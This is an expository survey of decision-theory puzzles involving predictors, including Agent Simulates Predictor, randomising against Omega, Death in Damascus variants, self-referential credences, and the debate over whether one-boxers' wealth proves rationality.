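An avoider benefits from computing power because it wants the prediction to be wrong. In Newcomb's problem, an agent usually gets the million because the predictor correctly expects it to take one box, and extra computing power can hurt the agent. Gary Drescher devised an example of this called Agent Simulates Predictor.

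The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it knows how the agent reasons and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can simulate the predictor from start to finish, so it does, and learns whether the closed box is full. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more either way. The predictor can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been too weak to simulate the predictor, it might have taken only the closed box, and the predictor could have foreseen this and filled that box.

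Drescher presented the problem as a challenge to updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT whose followers normally take one box. In one formal version, both sides search for proofs. The agent searches further but uses only the basic axioms of arithmetic, while the predictor uses the stronger axioms of set theory. Those axioms let the predictor find a short proof that the agent will take both boxes, even though it couldn't run the agent's whole search. If we swap their methods, the agent takes one box and gets the million.

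So a weaker machine can sometimes predict a stronger one. This is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, which rules out a shortcut that works for every program but not one that works for this program. The agent loses because it uses its power to discover the prediction and then treats the prediction as fixed. The power isn't harmful in itself, since the agent could use only a small part of it and decide early, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning to the end. It is hard to state a general rule for when an agent should do this.

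The bargaining game with the "$9" rock has a similar problem. An agent that can foresee that a stubborn opponent will name $9 does best to name $1, so a human opponent who knows this has a strong incentive to be stubborn.

### How much a random choice can guarantee

Randomness can protect an agent that has very little computing power. Suppose a hostile predictor hides a prize worth V in one of n boxes, and the agent may open only one. The agent opens box 1 with probability p₁, box 2 with probability p₂, and so on. The predictor can read these probabilities from the agent's program but can't foresee the outcome of the random draw.

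If the prize is in box i, the agent's expected payoff is V × pᵢ. The predictor therefore hides the prize in the box the agent is least likely to choose. As in the ten-box problem, the probability of choosing that box is at most 1/n, so the agent does best to choose every box with equal probability. An agent's *security level* is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever its opponent does. Here it is V/n, or $500,000 when $1 million is in one of two boxes.

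If the predictor also foresees the draw, it can always hide the prize in a box that the agent won't open. The security level is then 0, however many boxes there are. If the predictor foresees the draw with probability k and otherwise knows only the agent's probabilities, the agent can guarantee (1 − k)V/n. The agent with two boxes can guarantee $50,000 against a predictor that foresees nine coin tosses in ten.

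The predictor can hold the agent to V/n even if it knows nothing about the agent. If it hides the prize at random, with every box equally likely, the agent expects V/n whichever box it opens. So the most the agent can guarantee equals the least the predictor can hold it to. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that these two amounts are equal in every two-player game with finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss, provided both players may randomise.

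The draws have to stay secret, though. If neither player randomises, the agent gets nothing when it commits first and the predictor sees its choice, but gets V when the predictor commits first and the agent sees where the prize is. Secret draws remove this advantage of going second, and each player can publish its probabilities without losing anything. A predictor that foresees the agent's draw regains the advantage.

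Hibbard makes the same distinction. In his game, a player that produces truly random digits wins half the rounds whatever its opponent does, but an opponent with enough computing power can beat an algorithm whose digits only look random.

Scriven's avoider has an easier task than the agent looking for the prize, because it only has to miss one predicted option out of n. If it chooses at random, it escapes with probability 1 − 1/n. If it duplicates the prediction and acts against it, it always escapes. Scriven therefore put the gain over randomising at u/n, where u is the value of escaping. With a hundred options, the gain is only a hundredth of u.

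### Death in Damascus, with and without a coin

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus, which is another form of the game with two boxes. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. It values its life at $1,000 and dies if Death is in the same city. Death chose his city yesterday using a perfect forecast of the agent's choice, and he can't switch now.

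An agent that follows CDT has trouble settling on a choice. Let s be the probability it assigns to Death being in Damascus. Staying then has an expected value of 1,000(1 − s), and fleeing has 1,000s − 1. If the agent is 90 percent sure that it will stay, s is 0.9, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as the agent grows more inclined to flee, it also grows more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better.

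The philosopher James Joyce's solution is for the agent to keep revising its probabilities until neither option looks better. This happens when

1,000(1 − s) = 1,000s − 1,

that is, when s = 0.5005. At that point, according to Joyce, the agent may do either. It could also toss a coin with this bias, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* stipulates that Death can foresee the toss, since he would otherwise no longer be a near-perfect predictor. The agent dies every time, and in just under half of cases it has paid a dollar to die in Aleppo.

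In Random Coin, a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, survival is worth $1,000, fleeing is free, and the agent can pay $1 for a coin whose result Death can't foresee. If the agent buys the coin, it has a half chance of survival, so it expects $499 after paying. If it doesn't, Death foresees where it will go and it gets nothing. Yet an agent who follows CDT, at least in Joyce's version, doesn't buy. If s is the agent's probability that Death expects it to stay, then it values staying at 1,000(1 − s) dollars and fleeing at 1,000s dollars. Whatever s is, one of these is at least $500, which is more than the $499 it expects from buying the coin.

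| Agent's choice in Random Coin | Expected value under CDT if s = 0.5 | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $500 | $0 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $500 | $0 |
| Buy the coin | $499 | $499 |

A defender of CDT can correctly point out that buying the coin doesn't move Death, and that one of the free options would always have saved the agent. But the agent can't pick that option without the coin, because Death foresees every choice it makes by itself, so no agent without a coin ever averages the $500 in the table.

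An agent without a coin may still have an option that isn't too bad even if Death foresees it. In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies on the mountain gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. Meeting Death there is therefore worth $500, and surviving there is worth −$1. An agent who follows FDT climbs because it expects to meet Death wherever it goes. An agent who follows CDT doesn't, because wherever Death is, climbing is worth less than being in either city.

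The climb benefits the agent because Death's rule is to go where he expects the agent to be. A Death who wanted only to make the agent's result as bad as possible would foresee the climb and stay away. The agent would then be alive but a dollar worse off than if it had died in Damascus.

### Whether a predictor could foresee the draw

Someone with enough information could, in principle, calculate how dice will fall. Scriven suggested a quantum randomiser instead, because nobody could predict its results, even in principle, on the view of quantum theory he considered best supported.

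A physicist commenting on *The Unexpected Clanging* developed this into an argument against Omega. To simulate a quantum device exactly, Omega would need a copy of its state. No process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), so the random results in Omega's simulation won't match the real ones. The agent can also delay the draw until the last moment. If Omega is a few tens of feet away, light takes a few tens of nanoseconds to reach it, so Omega can't learn the result of a draw made in the last few nanoseconds before the deadline.

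Omega could still simulate the agent many times and learn that it goes left half the time. Omega would know the agent's probabilities but not the result of its random draw, so the agent could still guarantee V/n in the game with hidden prizes.

The commenter made exceptions for an Omega that can send signals faster than light, use a time loop, or control a simulation in which our whole universe is running, and for one that sabotages the random device or the agent. The argument still gives good reason to think that nobody could build a predictor that foresees every draw. But a philosopher can stipulate one, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* does for the biased coin, and in that scenario the agent's coin is useless.

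### Predictors that penalise randomising

A predictor that can't foresee a coin toss can still penalise the agent for relying on one. In his 1969 paper, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calls this restriction unmotivated and compares it to a rule against using logarithms while deliberating.

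The penalty does stop agents from gaining by randomizing, however. Suppose the predictor instead filled the closed box whenever the agent was more likely than not to take only that box. An agent who took only that box with probability 0.51 would always find the million there and would get the extra $1,000 in 49 percent of cases, for an average of $1,000,490.

Neal shows how randomising can also undermine the puzzle. Suppose half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80 percent of the time. But a participant who has decided on 0.8 can infer, before the random draw, that the closed box is full, so the outcome of the draw is no longer evidence about what the box contains.

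The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested another rule, under which the predictor fills the box with probability p if the agent will take one box with probability p. The expected payoff is then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. But the predictor may be much less accurate under this rule. If its random draw is independent of the agent's, the forecast matches the choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which falls to 1/2 when p is 1/2.

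In the game with hidden prizes, a penalty for randomising brings the agent's security level back to 0. The predictor removes the prize if the agent randomises, and otherwise foresees which box the agent will open and puts the prize in another. To enforce the penalty, the predictor only has to detect that the agent's procedure includes a coin toss.

### Whether reasoning can work like a coin

An agent might also randomise without a coin. In Neal's example, a participant decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Most people don't know whether the total is even until they do the sum, so for them it works like a coin toss. Whether the predictor can predict the result depends on how it works.

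Neal describes a predictor that someone could build today. It sorts people into categories and forecasts their choices from how people in each category tend to choose. In one of his examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 percent do. If the predictor forecasts each group's more common choice, it is right about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. It can be right about 77 percent of each by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14 percent of the larger one. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational in scenarios of this kind.

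Real choices may be about this predictable. In an experiment Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers. The program didn't exist, and 65 percent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted about 70 percent of the choices from those answers. Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. A predictor like this can't predict how the digits of a participant's phone number will affect the choice, so the mental coin toss is as good as a real one.

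According to Neal, an almost perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, which nobody can do at present. If such a simulation would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, a participant can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. Neal argues that CDT then recommends taking one box. As a rough calculation, suppose the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and, if it is the simulation, still cares about the real participant's money. Taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs the agent $1,000 if it is the real participant, so the expected gain is $499,500.

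If the predictor relies on several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that the participant may do best by randomising. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations, each with its own independent draw, and fills the box if at least two of them take one box. An agent who takes one box with probability p expects

1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p).

This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where the agent earns some eight cents more than it would by always taking one box.

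Neal also argues that CDT reasoning can itself lead inevitably to mental randomising in Newcomb insurance, a variant from Ahmed's work. This variant involves a sequence of decisions, and an agent who follows CDT may be unable to settle on a choice.

In Death in Damascus, an agent who follows Joyce's solution ends up with probabilities of 0.5005 and 0.4995, but these only describe what it expects to do and don't make its choice random. If the agent always breaks such ties by staying where it is, anyone who knows this habit can predict its choice. For the agent's reasoning to work like a coin flip, the choice has to depend on details the agent can't foresee, such as which argument happens to occur to it last.

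The predictor must also be unable to foresee these details. A predictor that used only categories would probably miss them. But Neal argues that no realistic method could produce Newcomb insurance, and the predictor in his version simulates thoughts. An accurate simulation would go through the same arguments as the agent, in the same order, and stop at the same place. Neal grants that it might predict mental randomising, and perhaps even coin tosses, since it would have to include the participant's surroundings. CDT reasoning could therefore protect an agent the way a coin does only if the simulation were inaccurate enough to end in a different choice. In Damascus, where Death foresees everything except Ahmed's coin, an agent that relied on its own indecision would still die.

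## What happens when the predictor targets the agent's beliefs?

A predictor can act on a forecast of the agent's beliefs as well as its actions. Chris Leong designed *The Unexpected Clanging* to show that such a predictor can trap an agent that never makes a choice. Death in Damascus has the same feature, but the choice between staying and fleeing makes it harder to see.

A monkey with a cymbal sits in one of two boxes and will clang the cymbal in one hour. Three seconds before the clang, the agent settles on its final estimate, p, of the probability that the monkey is in the first box. Omega simulated the agent's whole deliberation in advance, so it knew what p would be, and it put the monkey in the first box with probability q. If p is above 0, q is p/2. If p is 0, or if the agent has formed no estimate, q is 1. Suppose the agent knows this rule.

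The agent's estimate p is correct if it equals q. If p is above 0, q is p/2, which is less than p. If p is 0, q is 1. So no estimate is correct, and once the agent can no longer change its estimate, it knows the estimate is wrong.

Revising the estimate doesn't help. An agent inclined to say 0.4 can work out that q would then be 0.2 and say 0.2 instead, but Omega foresaw the revision, so q is 0.1. Each further revision halves both numbers. If the agent realizes that its estimates are approaching 0 and says 0 immediately, the monkey is certain to be in the first box. If the agent then changes its estimate to 1, q becomes 1/2.

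One commenter pointed out that the agent still knows how q depends on its final estimate. It can know that if it finishes on 0.1, the right figure is 0.05, but it can't finish on 0.05 and still be right. The commenter noted that this gives the agent an incentive to keep a second, hidden opinion that Omega doesn't target.

### How wrong each estimate is

If estimates are judged only by whether they are exactly correct, they all fail equally. Forecasters usually measure how far off an estimate was. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a probability of 0.9 that the monkey is in the first box scores 0.01 if it is and 0.81 if it isn't.

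The monkey is in the first box with probability q, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

For p above 0, we can substitute p/2 for q:

(p/2)(1 − 2p + p²) + p² − p³/2 = p/2.

At p = 0 the monkey is certainly in the first box, so the loss is 1.

| Final estimate p | Omega's probability q | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
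| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can bring its expected loss as close to zero as it likes by choosing a small enough p, but it can't reach zero. There is no best estimate, because half of any positive p is better. A commenter on *The Unexpected Clanging* similarly asked why it mattered if the estimate was slightly off when the agent could get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward. An agent that can write only three decimal places does have a best estimate, 0.001. Every implementable procedure has some limit like this on what it can write before the deadline, so the lack of a best estimate is a problem only for an idealised agent.

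Small estimates do well partly because they make the monkey easier to predict. The expected loss also equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the estimate is from the true probability. The second is the loss that even someone who knew q would expect, and it shrinks as q approaches 0. At p = 0.1, the first term contributes only 0.0025 of the expected loss of 0.05.

Log loss, which Sterkenburg applies to sequence prediction, leads to the same advice. It also approaches zero as p shrinks, but it is infinite at p = 0, because the agent has then given no probability to something certain to happen.

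### Fixed points

Omega's rule is a function, f, that turns an estimate p into a probability f(p). A correct estimate is a *fixed point* of the rule, a value of p for which f(p) = p. If the rule is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, it must have at least one fixed point. Because f(p) is a probability, f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so without a jump it must equal zero somewhere.

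Leong's rule escapes this argument because it jumps at 0. We can remove the jump while leaving most of the rule as it was. Let q still be p/2 when p is 0.01 or more. Below that, let q fall in a straight line from 1 at p = 0 to 0.005 at p = 0.01, so that q = 1 − 99.5p. A correct estimate then satisfies

p = 1 − 99.5p,

which gives p = 1/100.5, or about 0.00995. An agent that reports this number is exactly right about the probability.

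The correct estimate does not have the lowest expected Brier loss. When the reported probability p equals the true probability q, the expected loss is p(1 − p), or about 0.0099. An agent that reports 0.01 is wrong, since q is then 0.005, but its expected loss is only 0.005. Its estimate is less accurate, but reporting it makes the monkey's position more predictable. So an agent that wants the best score may have a reason to avoid a correct estimate even when one exists.

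Whether Omega can use a rule with a jump depends on how the agent states its estimate. If the agent gave p as an endless string of digits, Omega could read zero after zero without ever learning whether p was exactly 0 or very small, so it couldn't compute which part of Leong's rule to apply. In general, as another commenter noted, computable functions of real numbers are continuous, which guarantees a fixed point. But an agent with a deadline will give something like a fraction, which Omega can read in full. Omega can then use a rule such as "add 1/2, and subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more", which makes every estimate wrong by exactly 1/2.

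### Alice's promotion

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in cases where the truth of a proposition depends on somebody's *credence* in it (their degree of belief, from 0 to 1). *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice is bad at pretending. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

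This rule has a jump at 1/2 and no fixed point. It is also the rule a hostile predictor would choose to make Alice's Brier loss as large as possible. If her credence is x, she loses (1 − x)² when x is below 1/2 and x² otherwise. Unlike Leong's agent, she has a best option, a credence of exactly 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/4. That credence is still far from the truth, because if she holds it she certainly won't get the promotion.

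Michael Caie argued in 2013 that cases like this threaten a basic requirement of most formal theories of belief, that rational credences be *coherent*. Coherent credences obey the laws of probability, so credences in a statement and in its negation must add up to 1. According to Caie, an agent whose credences affect the facts should care only about how accurate those credences would be if it adopted them.

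To apply this test to Alice, let x be her credence that she will get the promotion and y her credence that she won't. If she is coherent, y is 1 − x, so the two squared errors are equal, and her total loss is at least 1/2. But if x is 1/2, she won't get the promotion, so setting y to 1 adds no error and her total loss is 1/4. Her most accurate credences therefore add up to 1.5, and Caie concludes that incoherent credences can be rational.

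The usual defence of coherence points the other way. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, discusses a 1998 argument by James Joyce, who showed that, on a range of accuracy measures, any incoherent credences are less accurate in every possible world than some alternative. For Alice's credences of 1/2 and 1, one such alternative is 1/4 and 3/4:

| Alice's credences (promotion, no promotion) | Total loss without the promotion | Total loss with the promotion |
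|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The coherent pair has the lower loss in both columns. But if Alice adopted it, she would get the promotion, and her loss would be 1.125. With the incoherent pair she wouldn't get it, and her loss would be 0.25. Joyce's argument compares credences within a column, as the argument for two-boxing compares choices in Newcomb's problem. Caie's argument compares only the results that Alice could actually get.

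Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's test partly because, as she shows, it can require an agent to have negative credences, to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, and to be wrong about its own credences. The credences it recommends also depend on how inaccuracy is measured. She suggests that an agent should instead use its current credences to estimate the accuracy of any credences it is considering. If Alice's current credence is c, a new credence of x has an expected Brier loss of c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x², which is lowest when x = c. So she has no reason to change her credence or become incoherent.

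This works only if Alice is uncertain of her own credence, because she can't be coherent if she understands her boss's rule and is certain what her credence is. If her credence is 1/2 or more and she is certain of that, she can infer that she won't get the promotion, so coherence requires a credence of 0. If it is below 1/2 and she is certain of that, coherence requires a credence of 1. Similarly, if Leong's agent knows both its estimate and the rule, it knows a better figure than the one it has given.

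A bookmaker who knows Alice's credence can also guarantee that she loses money. Suppose she will buy or sell, at a price of x dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if she gets the promotion. If x is 1/2 or more, the bookmaker sells her the ticket and it pays nothing. If x is below 1/2, the bookmaker buys the ticket from her, she gets the promotion, and she pays out $1. She loses at least 50 cents either way. Philosophers often treat a guaranteed loss of this kind as a sign of irrational credences, but here every credence leads to one. Campbell-Moore answers that Alice shouldn't use her credences as betting prices in this case.

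### Whether the most accurate belief is the rational one

In other cases a belief helps make itself true. Carr imagines a yoga student whose reliable teacher says that the student's chance of managing a handstand will equal their credence that they will manage it. Every credence is then a fixed point and correctly estimates the chance. For a credence of p, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 1/2 and zero at 0 or 1. A student who started at 1/2 and followed the standard rule for learning from evidence would stay there, but one who wanted to be as accurate as possible would become certain of success or certain of failure.

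Greaves found it intuitive that only the two extreme credences are rational here, but Carr denies this. She cites a case from the philosopher Selim Berker, in which a patient has an illness from which 80 percent of people don't recover, but she would recover if she believed she would. Her belief would then be true, but it seems wrong to say that rationality requires her to form it.

In Greaves's most troublesome example, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is c, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − c/2. If Emily trusts her eyes, c is 1, and her best credence that any given one of the ten will come out is 1/2, for a total Brier loss of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she is instead certain that no child is in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can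 be certain of that too. Her total loss is then only 1, from her false belief about the child she can see.

*Accuracy and the Imps* calls this offer a bribe. Under log loss, Emily would not gain by accepting it in full, since she would be giving zero probability to something true. But she would still gain by lowering c to 0.01, which would reduce her total loss, in base 2, from 10 to about 7.1. Yet it seems clearly irrational for her to believe that there is no child in front of her when she can see one. Greaves concluded that no version of epistemic decision theory, which applies decision theory to the choice of credences, seems able to match our judgements in every case like this, and that rational belief may not be a matter of getting the most accurate results.

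Carr accepts that conclusion and keeps the requirement of coherence. She admits, however, that if we judge credences by a rule that ignores what would happen if the agent adopted them, we can no longer justify the rule by saying that belief aims at truth, and we need another justification.

Some accounts would call an agent irrational whatever it believes if no correct credence is available to it. Bas van Fraassen based an argument for coherence on calibration, the match between an agent's credences and how often the things it believes turn out true. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, describes Caie's objection, in which a woman called Annie has no calibrated credence available. Van Fraassen's account makes her irrational, which Caie finds unwelcome. Caie's own test lets such an agent be rational if it picks the best credences available to it. Greaves and Carr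 give a different reason not to infer irrationality from inaccuracy, which is that Emily could improve her accuracy by believing something absurd.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about a proposition like Alice's. If the agent has no estimate, Leong's Omega puts the monkey in the first box. An agent that suspends judgement makes no false estimate, but if it knows this rule, it can infer where the monkey is. Once it infers this, its estimate is 1 and the true probability is 1/2.

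## Does losing to a predictor show that an agent is irrational?

Emily would hold more accurate beliefs overall if she denied the existence of a child she can see, yet doing so seems irrational. Newcomb's problem raises a similar question about money. People who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, and one-boxers think this shows who is choosing well. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), reports their taunt as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and the argument now goes by that name:

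1. People who take one box predictably end up richer than people who take both.
2. If people who choose one way predictably end up richer than people who choose another way, the richer group is choosing rationally and the poorer group isn't.
3. So taking one box is rational and taking both is not.

The dispute is over step 2, since step 1 follows from the description of the problem. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000.

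### Riches and opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that step 2 can beg the question. If it means that an agent should choose whatever has the highest expected payoff conditional on the choice, it restates EDT, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept it. Wells thinks one-boxers do better to argue that their greater wealth needs an explanation, and that the best one is that they choose better.

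This explanation works only in some cases. In a game Wells calls Bluecomb, the boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the closed box only for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is far richer because of eye colour, even though Blue gives up $1,000 every month and Green could never have done better.

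Two-boxers similarly argue that ending up poorer in Newcomb's problem doesn't show that they chose irrationally. Lewis quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if somebody is good at predicting behaviour and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded." He prefers "pre-rewarded", since the choice doesn't cause the reward. He says that two-boxers like him never turned down a million, because there was no million available when they chose. James Joyce made the same reply in 1999. Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* (2012) makes the point with smaller sums. One-boxers mostly choose between $100 in the closed box and $110 in both, while two-boxers mostly choose between nothing and $10. The two-boxers take the larger sum available to them, and the one-boxers would get $10 more if they did the same.

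In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the symptom of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, rather than having it. In Schwarz's game, for example, a two-boxer adds $10 to what she would otherwise have had, however little that was.

A one-boxer can reply that the comparison with eye colour is unfair, because Newcomb's predictor predicts the choice itself, while nobody gets blue eyes by choosing well. EDT also doesn't recommend one-boxing in Bluecomb if the agent knows its own eye colour, because the choice then gives it no further evidence about the box.

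Ahmed also discusses examples from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a bystander would step in if an agent were about to choose differently, but never has to. Many philosophers conclude that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed reads these cases as Newcomb problems, since the bystander acts on a prediction, and argues that anyone who draws that conclusion can't use the reply about opportunity against one-boxers.

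### Why Lewis called it a standoff

Lewis wanted Gibbard and Harper's moral to be common ground. He thought a good enough predictor could surely make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turned out to be. He tried to show this with a predictor that targeted EDT, but failed.

Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only if he forecasts the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there if the agent takes one box, and y the probability if the agent takes both. The extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, so one-boxing is the rational choice under EDT when x is greater than y + 0.001.

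- If x is greater than y + 0.001, two-boxing is the irrational choice, so the million goes to two-boxers. But then x is near 0 and y is near 1.
- If x is less than y + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the million goes to one-boxers. But then x is near 1 and y is near 0.
- If the two are equal, neither choice is irrational and nobody gets the million. But then x and y are both 0, so they don't differ by 0.001.

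A game that predictably enriches people for violating EDT is impossible because it contradicts itself. Once an agent expects a choice to come with a million dollars, EDT recommends that choice. A predictor could therefore enrich people who violate EDT only by surprising them, and Lewis admitted that two-boxers can't claim to be surprised, since they know what to expect.

He therefore called the argument a standoff, because one-boxers and two-boxers can each consistently hold their own view about whether the one-boxers' money proves anything. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Bales agrees that the argument doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

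### Parfit's Satan

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit supposed that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory of rationality is true, but he knows which one is, and whichever it is, he makes belief in it have bad effects by its own standard. If the true theory tells people to do what is best for themselves, those who believe it will have worse lives than those who don't. The theory may then advise them to believe something else, if they can, but it would still be true. So the fact that a theory's believers do badly can't by itself refute it.

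This defeats the version of the argument from riches that concludes CDT is false because people who believe it end up poor. It doesn't defeat the version about choices, because Newcomb's predictor pays people for what they do, whereas Satan punishes them for what they believe. A one-boxer can grant everything about Satan and still hold that a choice is bad if it predictably leaves people poor.

### A game with the same opportunities for everyone

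Wells thinks step 2 is sound when the agents have had equal opportunities, and he looks for a game of that kind in which EDT and CDT disagree.

A box holds either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on a fair coin. The agent must accept the box, but can either take it for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying the box doesn't change its contents, so agents who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while those who buy it lose $2,000 on average.

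Wells then adds a light and a predictor. After the coin has determined what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy. He turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and he forecasts taking, and turns it off if the box holds the invoice and he forecasts buying. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

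If the predictor is perfect, an agent that follows EDT buys the box whether the light is on or off. When the light is on, a buyer certainly has the cheque, because the predictor turns the light off for every buyer with an invoice. Buying therefore brings $3,000, while a taker has the cheque with probability 2/3 and expects about $2,667. When the light is off, a buyer has the cheque with probability 1/3 and expects to lose about $3,667, while a taker certainly has the invoice and loses $4,000.

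| | Average when the light is on | Average when the light is off | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, then buys | $3,000 (1 round in 4) | −$3,667 (3 rounds in 4) | −$2,000 |
| Looks, then takes for free | $2,667 (3 rounds in 4) | −$4,000 (1 round in 4) | $1,000 |
| Pays not to look, then takes for free | | | −$1,000 |

An EDT agent that foresees this pays the $2,000 to keep itself from looking, and loses an average of $1,000 a round. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free either way, and gains an average of $1,000 a round. Both find the cheque half the time, so Wells concludes that the CDT agent is richer because it chooses better.

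One objection is that the EDT agent loses only because it can't bind itself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind itself either, so this can't explain why the EDT agent does worse.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed defends EDT by denying that Wells has described a single decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's with equal opportunities. He extracts four problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well in each, though typically with better opportunities. He also offers a different case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's and end up poorer.

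The table shows how people can disagree about whether buyers and takers have equal opportunities. Buyers do better in both columns but worse overall, because they see the light off three times as often as on. Buyers and takers have the same chance of a cheque before anyone looks at the light, but buyers have the better chance once they have seen it, whether it is on or off. The answer therefore depends on when we compare their chances, and Wells's argument requires comparing them before anyone looks.

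Random Coin, the version of Death in Damascus with a coin for sale, poses a similar problem for CDT. Agents who refuse the coin do far worse than those who buy it, and because one city is always safe, a defender of CDT can't reply that only other agents had the chance to survive.

### Targeted problems

Two-boxers can't use Joyce's reply in problems that target a theory. In DP(XDT), the problem that targets an arbitrary theory XDT, everyone faces the same boxes with the same contents. Skalse points out that an agent who follows XDT and takes the $1,000 because the theory rules out the opaque box could have had $2,000 by taking the opaque box. The TDT agent who leaves $1,000 behind in drnickbone's problem could also have had more by choosing differently.

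We can excuse the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem by comparing what each act would have brought in the same circumstances. By that standard, the XDT follower targeted by the predictor made the wrong choice.

Skalse suggests that taking the $1,000 might still be right, because XDT's followers would have got nothing if following XDT had meant taking the opaque box instead.

But a follower of the rival theory, who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, isn't making a mistake either. Rationality would then depend on which theory an agent already follows, and Skalse doesn't see how to spell that out. He suspects it means that the two agents face different problems, since they would learn different things from their own choices. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent and a CDT agent who each know which theory they follow also learn different things from their choices. If that makes their problems different,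 one-boxers can't compare their winnings with those of two-boxers.

It also matters whether the targeted agent knows what its theory permits. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. Suppose XDT's follower knows what XDT permits, and so knows what is in the opaque box. If XDT permits only the transparent box, the follower knowingly takes $1,000 instead of $2,000. If XDT permits the opaque box, it permits taking a box that the follower knows is empty. Either way, XDT violates the principle. So a theory that always obeys Guaranteed Payoffs can't have a follower who knows its verdict here, just as Alice can't be coherent if she is certain of her own credence in her promotion.

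Such a follower has to choose before it knows what its theory permits, so taking a certain $1,000 may be sensible. Skalse notes that this isn't quite like turning down a lottery ticket that happens to win, because the agent's information entails what is in the box. But an agent with limited time may be unable to work that out before it has to choose. If it has worked it out and still takes the $1,000, Skalse's suggestion can defend XDT for recommending the transparent box, but not the agent's choice, because the agent would be $1,000 better off taking the other box.

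### Acts and dispositions

People who accept step 2 have to accept more than one-boxing. In another of Wells's games, the agent may look inside Newcomb's closed box before choosing, or pay a fee not to. An agent that follows EDT takes both boxes once it has seen the contents, so with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, it would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. An agent that looks and takes only the closed box, even when it is empty, averages $900,000 and pays no fee. Wells attributes this behaviour to an imaginary "insane theory" and says everyone agrees it is wrong. But FDT recommends this behaviour when the predictor works by simulating the agent, and FDT's defenders think it is rational because agents disposed to act this way do best.

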